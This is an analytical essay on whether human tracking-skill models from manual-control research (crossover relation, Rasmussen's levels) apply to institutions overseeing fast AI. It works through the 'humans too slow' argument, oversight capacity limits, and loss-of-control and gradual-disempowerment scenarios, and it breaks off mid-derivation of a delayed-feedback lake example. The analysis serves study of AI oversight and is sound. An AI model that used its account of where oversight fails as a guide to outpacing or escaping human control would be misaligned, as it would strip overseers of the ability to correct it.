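# Do models of human tracking skill apply to human control of institutions and AI?

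## Tracking models, Rasmussen's three levels, and what could transfer

Manual control is the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people steer vehicles and machines. Its basic experiment is the tracking task, in which a person moves a stick, wheel or pointer to keep something on target while disturbances push it away. Since the 1940s, engineers have used the same mathematics they use for autopilots to describe how trained people perform these tasks, and for some tasks the description predicts performance closely.

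People also use "control" more broadly. Central banks try to control inflation, health ministries try to control epidemics, and many people now doubt that anyone can control AI systems that act faster than their overseers. One form of this doubt is the bandwidth argument, which holds that people cannot control a process that changes faster than they can observe, decide and act. The argument takes its vocabulary from tracking research, but whether the results of that research also apply depends on which results are meant.

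### A dot, a line and a stick

In compensatory tracking, a person watches a dot move on a screen and uses a stick to bring it back to a fixed line. The dot's distance from the line is the error, the difference between the target (where a system should be) and the output (where it is). The person sees only the error, never the target or the output on its own. The stick acts on a controlled process, or "plant", whose output changes the error, which closes the loop. Experimenters make the target move in a random-looking way so that the person cannot learn its path and anticipate it.

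Processes differ in how they respond to the stick. In a rate process, holding the stick to one side moves the output at a steady speed, much as holding a steering wheel to one side changes a car's heading at a steady rate. In an acceleration process, holding the stick to one side makes the output move faster and faster. A car's sideways position responds to the steering wheel in roughly this way for a driver who can see only the nearest lane markings.

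McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO's aerospace research group, printed recordings of a professional instructor pilot at this task. With a rate process, the pilot's stick movements looked like a copy of the error, scaled up or down and 0.14 seconds late, with a few small wiggles on top. In symbols:

$$c(t) = K\,e(t-\tau) + n(t)$$

Here $e$ is the error, $c$ the stick movement, $K$ the strength of the response and $\tau$ the delay. The term $n$, which engineers call the remnant, is whatever is left over. The rest of the right-hand side is linear, so doubling the error doubles the response.

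A model of this kind, a linear response plus a remnant, is called quasi-linear, and its linear part is called the describing function. The psychologists Jagacinski and Flach point out that a human tracker is plainly nonlinear, but that linear models can still give reasonable predictions in some situations. The describing function is fitted to what one sort of person did with one sort of input and one process. McRuer and Krendel warn that the engineer needs a new fit when these conditions change.

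The same instructor pilot shows how much the fit can change from one process to another. With an acceleration process, the pilot's stick movements followed how fast the error was changing rather than how large it was, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. With a mildly unstable process, in which any deviation grows by itself until someone corrects it, the pilot went back to responding in proportion to the error, with a delay of only 0.07 seconds. McRuer and Krendel estimated these values by sliding the traces over one another until they matched by eye, so the second decimal is not very reliable. Still, the delay varied about sixfold for one person using one stick, so no single value can stand for the human delay even in this simple task.

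### The crossover relation

The pilot's adjustments follow a pattern. A rate process adds up (integrates) the stick's movement over time, and for such a process a simple proportional response will do. An acceleration process integrates twice, and by responding to the error's rate of change the person in effect undoes one of the two integrations. If the output merely copies the stick, the person supplies the missing integration. Whatever the process, person and process together end up looking much the same: like one integrator with a delay. McRuer and Krendel call this the crossover model, and it fits in one line:

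$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau_e}}{j\omega}$$

To read the equation, suppose that the error is a smooth wave of frequency $\omega$, in radians per second (one full cycle per second is about 6.3). $Y_p$ describes how the operator changes the wave's size and timing, and $Y_c$ describes how the process changes them. Their product is the effect of one trip around the loop. On the right, $1/j\omega$ represents an integrator, whose output is larger for slow waves than for fast ones. The exponential represents the delay $\tau_e$, which shifts the wave's timing without changing its size. The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ is the frequency at which a wave returns from its trip around the loop at its original size. Well below this frequency, corrections are strong and the output follows the target closely, while well above it, corrections have little effect.

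When trained operators tracked a target with frequency content up to 2.5 radians per second, spectral measurements for a rate process gave a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second (about three-quarters of a cycle per second) and a delay of 0.18 seconds. For an acceleration process, they gave 3.25 radians per second (about half a cycle per second) and 0.33 seconds. McRuer and Krendel say that such figures show people at their best, when they are highly motivated, well practised and paying full attention, without heat, noise or other disturbances. They also restrict the relation to frequencies near crossover. It fits the data badly at much higher or lower frequencies, but this usually has little effect on predictions of how the whole loop behaves.

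A loop of this form is stable only while the product $\omega_c\tau_e$ stays below $\pi/2$, about 1.57. If the operator corrects harder than that, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing. The products for the two processes just described are 0.86 and 1.07, so trained operators work at about 55 to 68 percent of the limit, which leaves a margin of stability but gives up some accuracy.

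### What "bandwidth" means here

In this field, bandwidth is a frequency, not a data rate. Engineers measure it by feeding the loop waves of rising frequency and noting the frequency at which the output has fallen by 3 decibels, to about 71 percent of the input's amplitude. The crossover frequency is a convenient stand-in because the bandwidth is never lower than that.

The 3-decibel threshold is a convention. *Series-Parallel Integrated Nonlinear Elastic Actuator applied to the lean motion* (2026) describes a motor for a bicycle simulator. In the key test, the output never shrank by 3 decibels at any frequency the engineers tried, up to 7 cycles per second, so the motor had no measurable bandwidth limit in that range under the usual definition. The engineers instead used the frequency at which the output lagged by an eighth of a cycle, which was 4.25 cycles per second. A bandwidth figure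 for a person or a ministry is therefore incomplete without a statement of how closely the output has to follow the input.

Control also gets worse gradually as the process speeds up, rather than failing at a sharp bandwidth limit. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for loops that obey the crossover relation. If the remnant is ignored and the target's highest frequency is well below the crossover frequency, the typical error, as a share of the target's typical swing, is about 0.58 times the target's highest frequency divided by the crossover frequency. With a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second, the error is about 6 percent of the swing for a target with content up to 0.5 radians per second, and about 24 percent for content up to 2 radians per second. Tracking experiments can't settle whether a 24 percent error counts as control, because that depends on what is at stake.

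### How narrow the established result is

Outside the laboratory, people seldom track like this. They can usually see where the target is heading, and they learn how it tends to move. *Manual control cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017), a review by engineers in the field, describes three stages of skill. In the compensatory stage, the person reacts to the error. In the pursuit stage, they also use the target itself. In the precognitive stage, they produce a learned movement without waiting for an error. Acting on a prediction or a learned pattern is called feedforward, as opposed to feedback.

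Mulder and colleagues hold that the field has models of single-loop compensatory tracking that everyone accepts and that predict how a well-trained person will adapt. They say it has no such models for the other stages. They call compensatory behaviour the exception in manual control and want their colleagues to start modelling the more common kinds of behaviour.

The best-confirmed model does not cover most of steering a car, so any transfer has to start from something narrower than driving. This problem is separate from the sceptic's usual worry that steering a car is very different from steering an economy.

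### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen came to the same subject through his work at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he helped design a reactor's control room there and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. In 1983 he proposed dividing skilled human behaviour into three levels, and designers of plants and cockpits still use this division.

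Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic. Once a person has formed the intention, they act without conscious attention, as in handwriting or riding a bicycle, and cannot say afterwards how they did it. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as a recipe, a colleague's instruction or a habit that worked last time. People can usually report their rules, but often not the goal behind them, because the situation itself triggers the rule. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs in unfamiliar situations, where people have no rule to follow. They have to state a goal, make a plan and test it, either by trying it or by working through a mental model of how the system functions.

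Rasmussen placed laboratory tracking at the level of skill, but considered it only a small part of that level. He thought that people rarely react to an observed error in real life, and do so only in slow, exact work such as assembly or drawing. Fast coordinated movement depends on feedforward, because the senses are too slow to correct the movement while it is happening. Thirty-four years later, Mulder and colleagues, who worked in the tracking tradition, reached much the same conclusion.

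Rasmussen paired the levels with a distinction between signals, signs and symbols, which are three ways of taking in the same information. He illustrated it with a flowmeter, a dial that shows how much liquid is passing through a pipe with a valve in it.

An operator may hold the needle at its set point by continuously correcting any deviation. The reading is then a signal, a quantity in time and space with no further meaning, and the operator is doing compensatory tracking. Or the operator may glance at the dial and follow a rule. If the needle is out of place, the rule is to adjust the flow when the valve is open and to recalibrate the meter when it is closed. Here the reading is a sign, which triggers a stored act without the operator having to think about the liquid. If the needle still shows the wrong value with the valve closed after recalibration, the operator has no rule left to follow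 and has to work out what could cause such a reading. One possibility is a leak. The reading is now a symbol, which the operator uses to reason about the system.

An operator can read the same dial in different ways, depending on intention and expectation, and people find it hard to switch between them. Rasmussen's evidence was operators' testimony to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator had read a high level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, as a sign of too much water, because the emergency procedure gave it that meaning. The procedure had been written for a different sort of accident. Another operator recalled that the crew kept searching for the right procedure and that nobody had written one. Neither man was slow in the sense of the crossover relation, and a shorter $\tau_e$ would have brought the wrong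 action sooner.

A single task can involve more than one of Rasmussen's levels. In the caption to his diagram, he noted that the levels are not alternatives and that they interact in ways the drawing barely captures. A driver on ice steers by skill while a conscious thought ("careful now") adjusts the whole performance. Practice moves a task to a lower level, so the same job can be knowledge-based for a novice and rule-based for a veteran. Rasmussen and Vicente later built on this in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, advising designers to support all three levels and never force a person to work at a higher level than the task demands.

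### What Rasmussen thought of stretching the models

By 1983 engineers were already extending models from optimal control theory to decisions in automated cockpits and process plants. These models treat a pilot as someone who picks the best response given noise and delay. Rasmussen wrote that whether extending them is useful depends on the nature of the task. If steering by hand is still an integral part of the work, it makes sense to start from a model of steering and extend it. If the operator only presses buttons, the steering part of the model may be unnecessary, and an engineer might do better to model the decision directly. He wanted a set of models, each reliable for its own kind of work, and a qualitative description of where each applies.

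He also thought that skill- and rule-based performance are the easiest to quantify and to test by experiment. Knowledge-based performance is hard to quantify and test, and so is the interplay between levels, for instance when an over-learned routine intrudes on a situation that calls for thought. Lecture slides from Delft University of Technology show the same pattern. They list the crossover and optimal-control models beside skill, a model called PROCRU beside rule, and two question marks beside knowledge.

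Rasmussen explains that skill is so much easier to model because people who have practised a task for long enough have adapted to it, so a model of their performance is mainly a model of the environment. Jagacinski and Flach make a similar point about the crossover relation. The regularity is a property of the human and the process together, because the human part changes whenever the process does. The fit reveals little about the person alone, mostly a delay and a few limits.

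If that is right, the neatness of the tracking results depends on long practice with a process that stays the same. Someone facing a new kind of crisis has had no such practice, so there is no particular reason to expect a stable curve.

Institutions may still be measurable, because much of what a government office does is routine, and routine work is rule-based, which in Rasmussen's scheme is easier to measure than knowledge-based work. Rasmussen was also writing about individual people at work. An institution has members working at all three levels at once, so assigning a single level to the whole institution extends his scheme and needs its own evidence.

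### Numbers, form and limits

Someone who applies tracking research to a ministry or to the oversight of AI could be claiming any of three things.

The claim may be that specific numbers, such as delays of a few tenths of a second and crossover frequencies of three to five radians per second, describe human control in general. These values depend on people's eyes, nerves and muscles and on the process being controlled, and they varied considerably even in the laboratory. They should be a fair guide where a person closes the loop by hand, but they provide no information about control by a committee.

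The claim may instead be about form. Perhaps an institution also responds roughly in proportion to a gap, after a delay and with a small remnant, but over months rather than tenths of a second. Cockpit results can't establish this. That requires fitting the model to the institution's records and checking how much the fit leaves unexplained and whether it holds when conditions change.

The most modest claim is that anyone who corrects a deviation after seeing it corrects it late, and that this delay limits how hard they can correct without making things worse. The limit applies to any controller, human or not. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives two everyday examples, the body's regulation of blood pressure after a person stands up quickly and a room's slow response to its thermostat, and notes that delay can also destabilise real-world nonlinear systems. A designer can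 allow for a known delay, but problems arise when something such as a worn part adds further delay and the controller doesn't adjust. Applying the limit requires estimates of the total loop delay (detection, decision and action) and of how fast the process moves.

One of the three can transfer without the others. For example, a driver on a clear road may see a bend two hundred metres ahead. The driver's nerves and muscles are about as slow as they were in the laboratory, so the numbers roughly carry over. The form does not, because the driver isn't waiting for an error. The delay doesn't hurt performance either, since the driver can begin the movement early. In fog and a gusting crosswind, with only the nearest lane markings in view, the same driver's task is very nearly McRuer and Krendel's acceleration process, and all three transfer.

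A fisheries regulator could be the opposite case. Suppose that every month the regulator compares the estimated stock of fish with a target and changes the permitted catch in proportion to the gap. The catch affects how fast the stock grows or shrinks, so the stock is roughly a rate process, and regulator and fishery together have the form of the crossover relation. Suppose also that counting, deciding and enforcing take a year. The laboratory numbers no longer apply, but the formula still works with a year in place of $\tau_e$. If the regulator tries to close the gap at a rate above about 37 percent per year, the stock will overshoot the target before it settles. At 157 percent, it never settles and swings around the target in four-year cycles. Real fish breed at their own pace, so this is a sketch and not advice. Here the form necessarily brings the limits with it, because a delayed response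 to an error is a delayed feedback loop. But delay can also limit a regulator without that form, such as one who ignores small gaps and bans all fishing after a collapse, because the response still comes a year late.

Only the limits from tracking models apply to the supervisor of a chemical plant. In this work, called supervisory control, the supervisor sets goals for an automatic controller, checks it at intervals and intervenes occasionally. They ignore small deviations, follow a written procedure when an alarm sounds, and think for twenty minutes about a strange reading. A linear model doesn't fit this behavior, and delays of tenths of a second don't matter. But a fault that doubles every minute would grow a millionfold in twenty minutes, and the vessel would burst long before then. We need only these two durations, not a model of the supervisor, to conclude that the response would come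 too late. Engineers therefore fit automatic trips that shut a plant down when such a fault appears. Once a working trip is in place, the supervisor's delay no longer decides the outcome.

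## The claim that humans are too slow to steer AI

The bandwidth argument is older than modern AI. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made it in *Science*, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He worried that a machine could finish its task before anyone understood how it worked, so criticism would come too late to matter. His examples included programs that learned from past games of checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them.

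### From a driver to a factory owner

Wiener argues that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know in time that it needs stopping. He writes that "human action is a feedback action", meaning that people act on information about what is happening. His first example is a driver whose car may run into a wall before the driver has seen the danger and stopped. He compares the lack of timely information to locomotor ataxia, whose patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they get no sensation of their own position. He also cites the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned while looking up the spell to stop the broom. In his last example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

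Wiener's article moves from a driver's bodily skill to the management of a factory with the word "similarly", and he doesn't show that a firm responds to trouble the way a driver does. The delays in the two cases have different causes. The driver gets the information at once and loses time in reacting and braking. The factory owner could presumably shut down the line within a day of deciding to, but loses six months because news of the unsold bottles doesn't arrive. A monthly stock count would have saved the factory without anyone reacting faster.

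In both cases, correction has to wait for information, and the whole delay is longer than the time available. Only the limits of delayed feedback carry over from the car to the factory, not the driver's reaction time or any model of how drivers respond. Those limits are enough to show that an owner may go bankrupt in this way, but not that owners generally will, because the time news takes to reach an owner depends on the firm's bookkeeping.

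Wiener expected difficulties whenever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so individual scientists see very little of the process they contribute to. If nobody can interrupt a fast machine once it has started, he argued, its makers had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. This remedy does not depend on faster people. In control terms it is feedforward, used because feedback has failed.

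### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the excerpt on Today in Science History, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says that any intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

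These lines don't address the point about speed. A car has no will, but it still hits the wall if the driver reacts too late. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, but the instruction was wrong and the owner found out late. Samuel's phrase about intentions specified in advance even describes the situation Wiener feared, in which everything depends on getting the instruction right at the start.

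The reply does bear on another part of the article. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing a duller Roman master, and that comparison depends on whether a machine can want anything. The press seems to have covered the dispute in those terms. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world. Samuel still disagreed with Wiener after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

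### The argument in six premises

The argument below is stated as strongly as possible, with AI in place of the bottle factory. Each premise is followed by a note on what, if anything, has to transfer from tracking research.

1. Once an AI-driven process starts to go wrong, only a limited time remains before the harm is severe or irreversible. (Nothing has to transfer. This is a claim about AI and its surroundings.)
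2. The people in charge steer by correction. They notice a deviation, decide what to do and act. (The barest outline of the form has to transfer, namely a response that follows an error. The response need not be linear.)
3. Their total loop delay is longer than the time that remains. (This needs numbers, and for a ministry somebody has to time the ministry.)
4. They cannot shorten the delay enough. (For a hand on a stick, the laboratory numbers are good evidence, because nerves and muscles set a floor. Much of a legislature's delay is procedure, and no tracking experiment can show how far that could shrink.)
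5. Nothing else acts in time. There is no automatic cut-out, no rule agreed in advance and no way to slow the process down. (Nothing has to transfer. This is a matter of engineering and politics.)
6. A correction that comes after the harm is not control. (This needs only the general limits on delayed feedback.)

If all six premises are true, people cannot control the process, and this conclusion does not depend on the crossover relation or a reaction time measured in a cockpit. But someone has to establish the third, fourth and fifth premises separately for each process and institution. The claim that nobody can shorten the delay is easy to doubt, since parliaments have passed emergency laws within days.

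The time left to act also depends on how early a problem is detected, not just on how fast the technology changes. Suppose a kind of AI-enabled fraud doubles every month. An agency that can detect it at a thousandth of the size at which it does serious harm has about ten months to decide and act, while one that detects it only at a tenth of that size has a little over three. Earlier detection roughly triples the time available, even though the fraud grows equally fast in both cases.

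### Models that change monthly and laws that take years

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. When the report came out, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, called the gap between technological progress and the ability to put safeguards in place a critical challenge (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The chapter *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also says that it is hard for governance to keep up with the pace. Its proposals include regular reviews of safety standards and an international network to monitor the technology.

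Bengio and colleagues cite no source for the comparison between months and years, and the passage contains no model of how legislators respond. Its references concern the example that follows, which is about rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make those thresholds less effective. This is a serious problem, but delay is only part of it. Even a legislature that could act overnight would miss the change if it kept measuring only the computing power used in training.

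The same report describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Part of the delay is therefore time spent waiting for evidence, which neither faster drafting nor faster people would remove.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists delays of 664 days for a flood-observation bill that names AI as a possible research priority and 445 days for a bill on AI training for the government's purchasing staff. It compares these delays with the fewer than 100 days between the launches of OpenAI's models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and warns that laws aimed at old risks may not fit new ones.

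The figures show that bills take longer than model updates, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that humans are too slow to steer AI. Neither bill was meant to steer GPT-5, and a purchasing officer's course does not become useless when a new version is released. The time between two launches also does not measure how long remains before some harm becomes severe. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* is more persuasive on risks from AI agents that interact with one another. Experts consider several sectors highly vulnerable to these risks, which have received little attention in policy so far. Passing laws faster would not necessarily correct that inattention.

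### Governance lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the most careful account of institutional delay, which it divides into three parts. Observational lag is the time before the deployment of embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act physically) and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review. Public statements and early consultations don't count as substantive responses. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions affected.

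This resembles the engineer's division of loop delay into detection, decision and action, but Liu did not take it from engineering. He cites work on labour economics, competition policy, technical standards and history, but no model of a human operator. He presents governance lag as a special case of the "pacing problem", a term from legal scholarship for the gap between fast technology and slow law.

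Liu proposes ways to measure the lags but doesn't report any measurements. He says there is still little direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots. His historical cases are also modest evidence. In Weimar Germany, the number of people out of work more than quadrupled in under three years, passing 6 million by early 1932, and institutions did not adjust in time. But Liu counts institutional lag as only one of several causes, and he says he uses the case as an illustration, not a prediction.

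Liu accepts that institutions are slow now, but he denies that they have to stay slow and does not conclude that they must fail. He wants them to settle some responses in advance. In his warehouse example, a review would start automatically if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent within a year while human hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. He says he invented these thresholds for illustration. Such a trigger takes part of the decision out of the loop, much as an automatic trip does in a chemical plant.

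He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which people often confuse with the argument from speed. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, and hard to change once those consequences are visible and the technology is embedded. This can be true of a slow technology, because the difficulty is that the controls lose their effect over time.

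Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) write in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to epidemics, where closing borders does the most good early, before the evidence is available. They conclude that governments need the capacity to act early and on a large scale. Scale is a separate concern from speed, because a regulator who reacts instantly but inspects firms one at a time will still fail if thousands of firms use the same faulty trading software. Kolt and colleagues therefore think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its risks.

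### Oversight as a channel with limited capacity

Other writers say the limit is how much people can handle. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in large companies, describes oversight as a channel whose capacity engineers should measure. It starts from the Law of Requisite Variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. The law holds that a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. A clerk with three forms for ten kinds of request will mishandle some requests, however fast the clerk works.

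From this they derive a condition for adequate oversight:

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

Here $V_{\text{agents}}$ is the peak variety of the agents' behaviour, $V_{\text{human}}$ is the variety that the human overseers can handle unaided, and $G$ is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting, summaries and escalation of unusual cases. Telukunta and colleagues say that human variety is fixed, while the agents' variety grows steeply with their number and freedom. In the worst case, interactions grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The researchers conclude that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially".

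The mathematics does not establish that. They also state the law in the language of information theory:

$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is, while $A$ is the agents' behaviour and $O$ is the oversight. The right-hand side is the amount of information that $O$ and $A$ share, which by a basic theorem can never exceed $H(O)$, so the inequality is always true. It holds even for an overseer who never does anything, because both sides are then zero. The argument therefore depends on the simpler condition above and on the premise that human variety is fixed, which is stated without a measurement. That premise is plausible for one person, but a company can increase its variety by hiring more people and having them specialise.

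Of the current texts, this one is closest to research on human operators, because it cites Thomas Sheridan, who formalised supervisory control. However, it does not use a fitted model of the supervisor. It uses control theory at length to describe the AI agent, with the task as the target and safety checks as the feedback.

A shortage of capacity in this sense, which is different from the tracking engineer's bandwidth, can cause delay. If a reviewer can settle 50 cases a day and 60 arrive, the backlog after 100 days is 1,000 cases, and a new one waits 20 days. The reviewer still settles each case as quickly as before, so reaction time doesn't cause the wait, and a second reviewer or a better filter would end it. Telukunta and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, a larger $G$, so their argument is against human oversight without tools.

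### Speeding up one side or slowing the other

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a more extreme mismatch, in which AI drives a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less while human institutions do not speed up to match. People would then have only a few years to make decisions that earlier generations could spread over a lifetime. The argument depends on the relative pace of technology and institutions, not on any measured human delay. It also depends on a forecast of such rapid progress, and is only as strong as the case for that forecast.

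Another way to reduce the mismatch is to slow AI development. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* took the same position. Anyone who proposes this accepts that institutions are too slow for the present pace but believes the pace can be changed. If it works, institutions will have more time to respond and won't need to become faster. Models of a human operator can't help predict whether rival companies and countries would keep to a slower pace, because that depends on their incentives.

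### Does the process really outrun people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that the process is as fast as the argument requires. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the use of AI in the economy. They argue that a new capability changes little until firms build products on it and people reorganise their work around it, which takes time. In their view, the slowness of people and organisations, which the bandwidth argument treats as a handicap, also slows the process that people are trying to steer.

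They can be right about this while Bengio and colleagues are right that capabilities change monthly, because the two claims concern different speeds. The disagreement is over which speed matters for a given harm. The speed of adoption probably matters most for the replacement of office workers. When a company has already connected an AI agent to its network, what matters is how much the agent can do before somebody checks on it. Liu describes an intermediate case, robots, which spread slowly at first because they need capital, safety certificates and changes to the site. Once they are in place, a software update can improve all of them. An institution used to the slow spread of robots might be poorly prepared for how quickly they can change after that.

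In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object to the way many schemes for classifying autonomous systems picture the human overseer as either inside or outside a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They point out that John Boyd, the American air force strategist who devised the loop, put nearly all its complexity into orienting, which means making sense of the situation, while the schemes concentrate on deciding and acting. Familiar failures, such as lost awareness of the situation or misplaced trust in the machine, are mostly failures of orientation, as was the Three Mile Island operator's misreading of the pressurizer level.

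They accept part of the argument from speed. Real-time oversight works only if the overseer can intervene before the damage occurs, which depends on how fast the system and its harms are compared with human attention and reaction time. Nobody can oversee a car's fuel injection stroke by stroke, so engineers fix its limits in advance. In other cases, the obstacle is a lack of understanding rather than speed. When a language model changes the code of a complicated program, watching it live achieves little, because often even the program's developers don't understand the effects of a change. A slower model would help only if the developers used the extra time to work out those effects.

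People can also undo some harms. A bank that discovers a fraud after the event, for example, can sometimes reverse the payment. But Manheim and Homewood say that review after the fact is not sufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI systems, and that where a failure could kill people, overseers have to be able to stop it beforehand. The bandwidth argument is therefore strongest where harm is fast and irreversible and nobody has specified safe limits in advance.

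### Too slow, or no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, often comes up in the same discussions but describes a different way of losing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the mechanism. As AI systems become more capable than human experts, they replace people at work and in economic decisions, until people are no longer relevant there. AI-generated material transforms culture. The state comes to run on AI and works effectively, but without democratic participation. Institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and in practice this cannot be reversed.

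All of this could happen slowly, over fifty years, with newspapers reporting every step. Striking workers have influence because production stops without them. If production can continue without them, a strike will achieve nothing, even if it starts the day a bad decision is announced. The equivalent in the tracking task is a person who sees the error and promptly moves a stick that someone has disconnected.

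Reacting too slowly and losing influence are separate problems, and faster reactions would solve only the first. If the people in charge could react at once, Wiener's factory owner would be saved, and so would a regulator whose only fault was to act six months late. Citizens whose taxes, labour and votes no longer mattered to their government would be no better off. Similarly, slowing AI down can fix a mismatch of speed, but it only postpones the loss of influence unless people use the time to secure their place in decisions by other means.

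Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out feedback that would oppose it, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. Such opposition has more chance to form when the process is slower, so his objection is stronger against a gradual scenario than against a sudden one. He does not show that the opposition would be strong enough. That depends on whether people still have some means of pressure by the time they organise, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose those means.

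A shortage of time can also lead to a loss of influence. If managers cannot review their firm's agents' decisions quickly enough, the firm may stop asking them to, and some years later it may employ nobody who can. Slowing the agents down then would not restore the managers' control, because nobody at the firm could review the decisions even with more time.

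## What control mathematics requires of any controller

To fit a model of a regulator, researchers need a record of its responses, made under conditions that few institutions meet. They need only a growth rate, a delay and some idea of how strong the correction can be to work out a limit on what any regulator can do.

An invented lake illustrates both. Its managers want to keep 50 hectares of it covered in water weed, because fish shelter there. Left alone, the weed doubles every ten days, so a crew cuts about 3.5 hectares a day, as much as 50 hectares of weed adds. This balance is unstable. If the weed spreads to 51 hectares, it grows faster than the crew cuts it, and the one-hectare excess doubles every ten days. A shortage doubles at the same pace, because the crew then cuts faster than the weed grows. The doubling time is $D$. The loop delay, $T$, is the time taken by the aerial survey,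 the managers' meeting and the change in the crew's work.

### What a describing function needs

McRuer and Krendel could describe their pilot by a gain and a delay because the laboratory had set up all the other conditions. To describe the lake's managers this way, an analyst has to find the same conditions at the lake.

A controller must have a single measured error. For the lake, it is the difference between the weed's area and 50 hectares. A finance ministry may want low inflation, full employment and a quiet election year, and may weigh them differently from month to month. If the analyst picks the ministry's target after seeing what it did, almost anything it did will look like correcting an error.

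The disturbances have to keep the same character throughout the record, because the fit depends on them. Suppose the managers have only two orders: cut at full speed, 7 hectares a day, when there is too much weed, and stop when there is too little. Compared with the standing cut of 3.5 hectares, their response is always 3.5 hectares a day up or down, however large the error is. This is far from linear, but it still has a describing function. If the error swings as a smooth wave of amplitude $A$, the gain of the best-fitting linear response is

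$$N(A) = \frac{4M}{\pi A}$$

where $M$ is 3.5 hectares a day. For swings of 10 hectares the gain is 0.45 per day, and for swings of 20 hectares it is 0.22, although the managers follow the same rule in both cases. Someone who fits the model in a calm year and applies it in a rough one will expect twice the response that comes. The remnant holds about 19 percent of the variation in the orders (as a mean square), since an order that jumps between two values is not a smooth wave.

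The disturbances also have to come from outside the loop. In a tracking experiment the experimenter supplies them by moving the target, but in an office's records much of the variation may come from the office's own erratic decisions. In the extreme case, nothing disturbs the weed except the managers' erratic decisions. The error is then the lake's response to their orders, so dividing orders by errors gives the inverse of the lake's behaviour ($1/Y_c$, apart from the sign). The fit could look excellent even though it contains no information about how the managers respond to weed.

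The controller's behaviour must also have settled. If the managers corrected 5 percent of the error per day in their first year and 15 percent in their second, a fit to both years gives a figure near 10 percent, which describes neither year. Elections and reorganisations cause the same problem in a ministry. Statisticians would otherwise prefer long records, but these contain more such changes.

Lastly, the process must not react to being modelled. Weed grows the same way whether or not anyone has worked out the managers' habits, but firms that learn an inspector's habits can plan around them, which changes the process the analyst measured.

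An institution may meet all of these conditions for a time, but someone has to check that it does. The limits that follow don't depend on the conditions in the same way. They apply even to managers who are erratic or still learning, and the quantities in these limits are properties of the weed, the calendar and the boats.

### Correcting in proportion to the deviation

Suppose the managers respond in proportion to the deviation they know about, which is $T$ days old by the time the crew acts on it. If $x$ is the deviation in hectares, then

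$$\dot{x}(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-T), \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{D}$$

The first term is the deviation's own growth, about 6.9 percent a day for the lake. In the second term, $k$ is the fraction of the deviation that the managers try to remove each day.

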